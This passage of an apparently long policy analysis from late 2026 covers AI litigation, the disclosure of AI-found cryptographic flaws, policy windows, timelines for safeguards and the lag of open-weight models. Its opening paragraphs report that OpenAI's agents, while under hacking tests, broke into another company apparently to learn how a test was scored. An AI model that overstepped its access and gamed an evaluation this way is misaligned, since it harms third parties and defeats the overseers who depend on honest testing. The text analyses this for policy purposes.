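Foreseeability is likely to be a central dispute. California can point out that an OpenAI team noticed activity on the agents' message board in late May, and it may try to obtain the warnings that executives reportedly dismissed. OpenAI can reply that its leaders did not know how important that activity was. It can also argue that nobody would expect an agent to attack another company just to learn how a test was scored. That argument may not help much, because a plaintiff usually only has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.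 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so an unauthorised break-in was an obvious danger.

A group of nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, had filed a broader case four days earlier. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

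Those warnings make it hard for the companies to call the danger absurd, but most of the warnings, including Evan Hubinger's, concern future systems. The nonprofits also face a procedural obstacle: since 2004, private plaintiffs have generally been able to sue under California's main law on unfair business practices only if they lost money or property because of the practice. A possible future extinction does not meet that test, so the nonprofits would need to show a present loss.

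The remedy the nonprofits want makes their case even harder to win. A judge can order a company to repair a defective safety system or pay for damage. To stop an entire line of research at five companies, a judge would have to weigh medical benefits, military competition and the chance of catastrophe, which judges normally leave to legislators. In California's case, the court has to assess one company's conduct in one incident, which is much more familiar work for judges.

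Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can produce information, because plaintiffs whose case survives early motions to dismiss can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Neither the accord nor the June order gives anyone that power over a developer. The public might still see little, since judges often seal trade secrets and companies often settle before trial. Courts can also usually act only after somebody has been harmed, so lawsuits are poorly suited to managing a danger that might be irreversible.

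### The cryptographic findings

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

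Officials had been preparing for the news. On December 2 the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The next day, Faisal reports, the White House and the six accord companies said that recent advances in AI did not pose an immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use. This confirmation matters because outsiders could not check the work.

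Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw and wait for a repair before publishing the details. A weakness in a widely used algorithm is harder to handle because no single company can repair it. Banks, hospitals and governments all have to replace the algorithm in their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. But an organisation that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide what to replace first, so it has to replace everything or trust somebody who has seen the findings.

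The companies did not treat all cryptographic research as secret. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. One described a new attack, but a panel of cryptographers found that it did not break the American standards, so the company could publish it. Withholding only findings that threaten systems in use is more sensible than closing off the whole field, and it leaves the public enough published work to judge the companies' general competence.

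So far the secrecy has held, and officials gained time to warn sensitive networks before attackers knew what to look for. This is good evidence that voluntary secrecy between a small number of companies and the government can work for a few days or weeks, but weaker evidence that it can work for longer. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third with similar models could do the same. Competitors and foreign intelligence services also learned from the companies' announcement that a search would be worthwhile.

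The arrangement depended on the companies' consent, as the NSA's arrangement with academic cryptographers did in the 1980s. Officials could not ordinarily have classified the findings. If Anthropic had wanted to publish, officials could have asked a judge to stop it, as the government did in the *Progressive* case, but that case relied on the Atomic Energy Act, and cryptography has no equivalent law.

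The two companies that paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request may not have agreed entirely freely, because both knew what had happened to Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon. But they also had good reasons of their own to agree. They use the same encryption as everyone else and would have shared the blame for an attack. A university team or foreign developer that found the same weaknesses would have less to lose by publishing them, and the NSA might not learn of the discovery until the paper appeared.

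## December 2026: whether there is only a short time left to act

Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their cryptographic findings secret only until somebody else makes the same discoveries. Many advocates of government control think officials can likewise control frontier AI as a whole now, but not for much longer. In September Miotti urged governments to ban superintelligence "while we still can".

The claim that there is only a short time left to act can be technical or political. A technical window closes when a model becomes too capable, too widely copied or too deeply embedded in the economy for a government to control. A political window closes when public attention fades and laws can no longer pass. Either can close first. In the 1990s, for example, American officials were still enforcing export rules on encryption when people abroad could already get strong encryption programs.

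### How political windows open and close

The best-known account of political windows is the one political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), Kingdon described three separate "streams", rather than a sequence in which officials notice a problem, ask for solutions and then pick the best one. In the problem stream, attention jumps to an issue, often after a disaster. In the policy stream, experts and campaigners develop solutions, which can take years. In the politics stream, politicians gain a motive to act, perhaps because an election has changed who holds power. A window opens when the three streams come together, and most windows close before anybody uses them.

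Attention shifts faster than bills can be drafted, so a solution usually has to exist before the crisis. Kingdon writes that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They may therefore use a crisis to promote a measure that was designed for something else and would not necessarily have prevented it.

A window of opportunity can close because the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, an important official leaves, or people can't agree on a single solution, according to Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners. This can happen quickly. *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, reports that support for stricter gun laws can jump by up to 20 percent after a mass shooting, but that public interest generally fades within a month.

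A disaster does not always open a window for policy change. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of research since Kingdon, cites the finding that the effect depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to respond. Later researchers also distinguished the window for getting an issue onto the agenda from the window for a decision, when party numbers and vetoes matter more. Kingdon's model is easier to apply to the past than to the present, because the clearest sign that a window was open is that a law passed. Cairney has complained that most scholars use the model superficially.

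### The politics of late 2026

Conditions were good for getting AI onto the agenda in autumn 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face had an identifiable cause and victim, campaign groups were ready, and members of Congress had already drafted bills. Then Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027, but President Trump can veto its bills until January 2029. The White House accord could also make the problem seem fixed, especially if the companies meet its December and January deadlines.

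*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 American adults in which 64 percent agreed with that statement, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Another 8 percent thought development was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

Public support for stronger measures depends on what is proposed. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. These views are consistent, because a ban on superintelligence would still allow other AI work.

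AI also competes with other issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the war with Iran as voters' top concerns. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the September survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Even broad support may not produce a law. Maricopa Community Colleges point out that over 90 percent of Americans have backed universal background checks for gun buyers, but Congress has not enacted them.

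Signé describes a 2024 study which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress when people discussed AI's economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics. If that pattern holds, the new Congress is more likely to respond to worries about jobs than to worries about losing control of AI. But the study came before the extinction warnings of September 2026, which may have changed the pattern.

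Campaigners who miss a political window can wait for another, so missing one does permanent damage only if the technical window closes before the next political one opens.

### A test for the technical window

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that secure data centres take years to build while AI is advancing towards human-level ability within months. The argument amounts to a simple test. A safeguard is ready in time if

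time to decide + time to build < time until the dangerous capability exists.

The first two quantities are easier to estimate than the third. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study by the legal research institute LawAI, examined how fast the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis. It found that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. Security clearances can take longer. On secure data centres, Nevo wrote that the United States was "years away" from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, and he set out a plan for a national effort lasting two to three years.

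The table applies the test to steps that begin in January 2027, if the dangerous system arrives in January 2028.

| Step | Time needed | Basis for the figure | Ready by January 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter to one company | Days | Commerce's letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes |
| Executive order and testing rules | About four months | From Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April 2026 to the August framework | Yes |
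| Hiring outside experts | Three to six months | LawAI | Yes |
| Major regulation | At least seven or eight months | Mark and Scher | Perhaps, with little time for companies to comply |
| Secret clearance | Several months | LawAI | Probably |
| Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence | Six months to over a year | LawAI | Perhaps |
| Statute | One to two years after a disaster | The 1946 nuclear secrecy law; the 2005 law on the electricity grid | Unlikely |
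| Top Secret clearance for a company | 18 months | Anthropic's clearance | No |
| Protection against most state attacks (SL4) | At least 18 months to two years | Expert interviewed by Harris and Harris | No |
| Data centre secure against the most determined states (SL5) | About three years | The upper end of Nevo's schedule | No |

Construction that starts in January 2027 and takes three years would end in January 2030, too late for a system that arrives in 2028 but ten years before one that arrives in 2040. Every step in the table would be finished by 2040, but only export letters, executive orders, expert hiring and probably Secret clearances would be finished comfortably before a 2028 arrival.

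Delays add up when one step has to wait for another. If Congress took a year to create an inspectorate and the inspectors then waited a year for Top Secret clearances, they could not start until January 2029. If officials began clearing likely inspectors while Congress was debating, the inspectors might start in January 2028. The government can therefore save a year without hurrying Congress or lowering clearance standards.

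A measure can pass the test and still not work. An export letter can take a model off the market in an evening, but it cannot strengthen the model's safeguards or make its developer's servers harder to break into. A secure data centre that opens too late to protect one system may still protect the next.

### What a year's delay costs

Forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive differ by more than 20 years, so a planner has to work with probabilities. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the critical system arrives before 2030, a 10 percent chance that it arrives during 2030, and a 60 percent chance that it arrives later or never. A secure site that is begun in January 2027 and takes three years to build has a 70 percent chance of being ready in time. Starting a year later lowers that chance to 60 percent, because the system might arrive during 2030, before the site opens.

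Someone who is certain that the critical system will arrive in 2028 has little reason to hurry a three-year building project to prepare for it, because the project would finish too late. They should put more effort into measures that take months. The case for starting construction immediately is strongest for people who think the system is likely to arrive in the early 2030s.

### Copies that nobody can recall

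Even a perfectly timed control on American companies may not last, because other developers publish the weights of models with similar ability, and nobody can recall the copies.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with earlier closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. It also tested them on simulated company networks, including one with about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The best open model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On the networks it matched one released just under seven months earlier. AISI gave the network result less weight because it had tested the models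 on fewer networks than tasks. The networks also lacked human defenders, so they were easier targets than a well-protected company.

CAISI, the American testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from February 2026 in hacking ability, but to one from December 2025 in overall ability. The research group Epoch AI made separate estimates. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measured general ability, and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measured hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from October 2025.

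| Evaluator | Open models tested | Lag in general ability | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Not measured | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models up to October 2025 | About 3 months | Not given |
| Edwards and Emberson | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Not given |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Not measured | 4–7 months |
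| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Not given | 6–7 months |

These figures put the lag at several months but do not show a steady trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, while Epoch's estimates of the gap in general ability rose slightly. The two groups use different tests, so their numbers do not form a single series.

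In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. That is one comparison on one kind of task, and Lee and Barry's broader measure still put the lag at six months or slightly more. The difference matters little, because either lag is much shorter than the time needed to pass a statute, clear a company for Top Secret work or build a secure data centre.

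Open models can already do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

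Suppose the company in the earlier example finishes its model for finding software flaws in January 2027. If the lag stays between four and seven months, a similar model could become available for anyone to download sometime between May and August. An order that restricted only this company would give banks and hospitals a few months to repair their systems. AISI also treats the gap as preparation time for defenders. This is a strong reason to give defenders early access to the best models, but it does little to justify banning one company's product indefinitely.

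American policy might lengthen the lag. The House committees say much of China's apparent progress comes from training on answers that Chinese developers obtained from American models through fraudulent accounts. If so, blocking those accounts would slow Chinese developers, but it would help less if most of the progress comes from their own engineering. Beijing could also lengthen the lag outside China by restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which it has reportedly considered.

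Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July.

### Dependence and lobbying

A government may also lose control of a technology because too many people rely on it. The House committees compare Chinese AI with Huawei's telecommunications equipment. A congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment.

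Officials would find a model harder to trace than a radio mast, because a company can download it, modify it, rename it and build it into another product. But a model may be easier to replace. The committees estimate that replacing one can take months of work, whereas the telecommunications programme took years. Dependence therefore makes control slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

The same problem applies to American models. Legion LegalTech had built its product on Fable when Commerce cut off access in June. As more hospitals, banks and software companies build on one model, shutting it down harms more people who have done nothing wrong, and officials have more reason to hesitate.

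Lobbying affects the political window more directly, because it can lengthen the time to decide. Signé cites researchers who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs". These companies can draw attention to some problems rather than others, present their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. The May 2026 draft order is a possible example. Some technology executives reportedly opposed it before Trump shortened its testing period. But OpenAI reportedly supported the draft, so the companies do not always take the same side.

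### Acting early or waiting

The argument for acting early is that acting too late could do more harm than acting too soon. Building a secure data centre ten years before anyone needs it wastes money, but if it is built two years late, a foreign state may already have the model weights. LawAI adds that most people with the skills to handle an AI emergency work outside government. An agency that starts looking for them after the emergency begins will wait months for people it needs within days.

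Arnold, who wants more government control, summarises the opposing view that companies already have strong reasons to avoid a disaster or Chinese dominance, so the government should let them innovate while using export controls to slow China down. This argument underrates the harm a company can cause to others without suffering the consequences itself, and there are better reasons to wait.

One reason to wait is that early rules may target the wrong thing. Better training methods made the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order less effective, and the pre-release review in Trump's June 2026 order would have come too late to prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face. Legislators who had waited until August would have known to regulate the test site as well. But they would have learned this from an accident, and they may not be able to learn from a much worse one.

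Another reason is that emergency powers can outlast the emergency, as invention secrecy orders did under President Truman's 1950 declaration. Officials who gained the power to classify AI research during a crisis might also keep it for decades, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to show that the danger had passed.

### Reversible and triggered measures

Some proposals try to meet both concerns. Nevo proposes preparing SL5 as an option. LawAI proposes a reserve corps of experts who already have clearances and train together, and contracts that keep specialists on call. Neither plan restricts a company doing ordinary work, and officials could abandon either if the danger did not appear.

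Arnold proposes stricter rules for more capable models. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose more, test for safety and keep sensitive assets such as weights secret. High-risk models would require secure data centres, cleared staff and secrecy about training methods. Officials would sort models by criteria such as how independently they make decisions, how well they plan, and whether they hold on to their goals when someone tries to change them.

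A trigger of this kind answers the objection that heavy rules might burden harmless models, but it needs reliable tests that developers cannot game. It also speeds up only the decision. If a model reaches the top tier in 2028 and a secure site then takes three years to build, the model will stay on an ordinary server until 2031. A trigger works well for an export restriction, which takes days to impose, but somebody has to build most of a secure data centre before the trigger goes off.

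The government could therefore start the slow work now and postpone the restrictions. In 2027 it could give inspectors security clearances, build one of Nevo's small pilot sites and write the standards for a shutdown order. The software-flaw company would continue as before unless its model crossed a published threshold. The main cost would be money, but the spending also has political effects, because officials and contractors who run an expensive secure site will have an interest in finding models to put in it.

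Congress could limit that pressure by making the restrictions expire unless it votes to renew them. Expiry dates are also risky, as the lapse of the chemical plant security rules showed. Congress could put an expiry date on the power to restrict a model but make inexpensive duties, such as reporting break-ins, permanent.
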